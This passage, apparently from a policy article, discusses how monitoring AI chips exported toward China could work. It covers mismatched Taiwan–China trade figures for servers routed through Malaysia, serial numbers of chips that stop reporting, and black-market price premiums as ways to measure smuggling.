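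Monitoring would also improve intelligence. Nanos and colleagues found that China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Taiwan records a shipment's first destination, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The category includes ordinary servers, which China may lawfully buy, but the high average value of servers from Malaysia and Indonesia suggests that many contain AI chips. The analysts, who sell data on the chip industry, estimate the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026.

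BIS can see from such figures that chips are leaking through Malaysia, but not which company is responsible. The serial numbers of chips that stop reporting would point to particular buyers, and an investigator could compare the number of these chips with the trade figures to see whether the register was catching most of the leak or only a small part. Black-market prices would provide another test, because the premium that Chinese buyers pay over the normal price should rise if monitoring makes smuggling harder. Rising demand would also increase the premium, so analysts would need to compare premiums on models that regulators monitor closely with those on older models that they do not.
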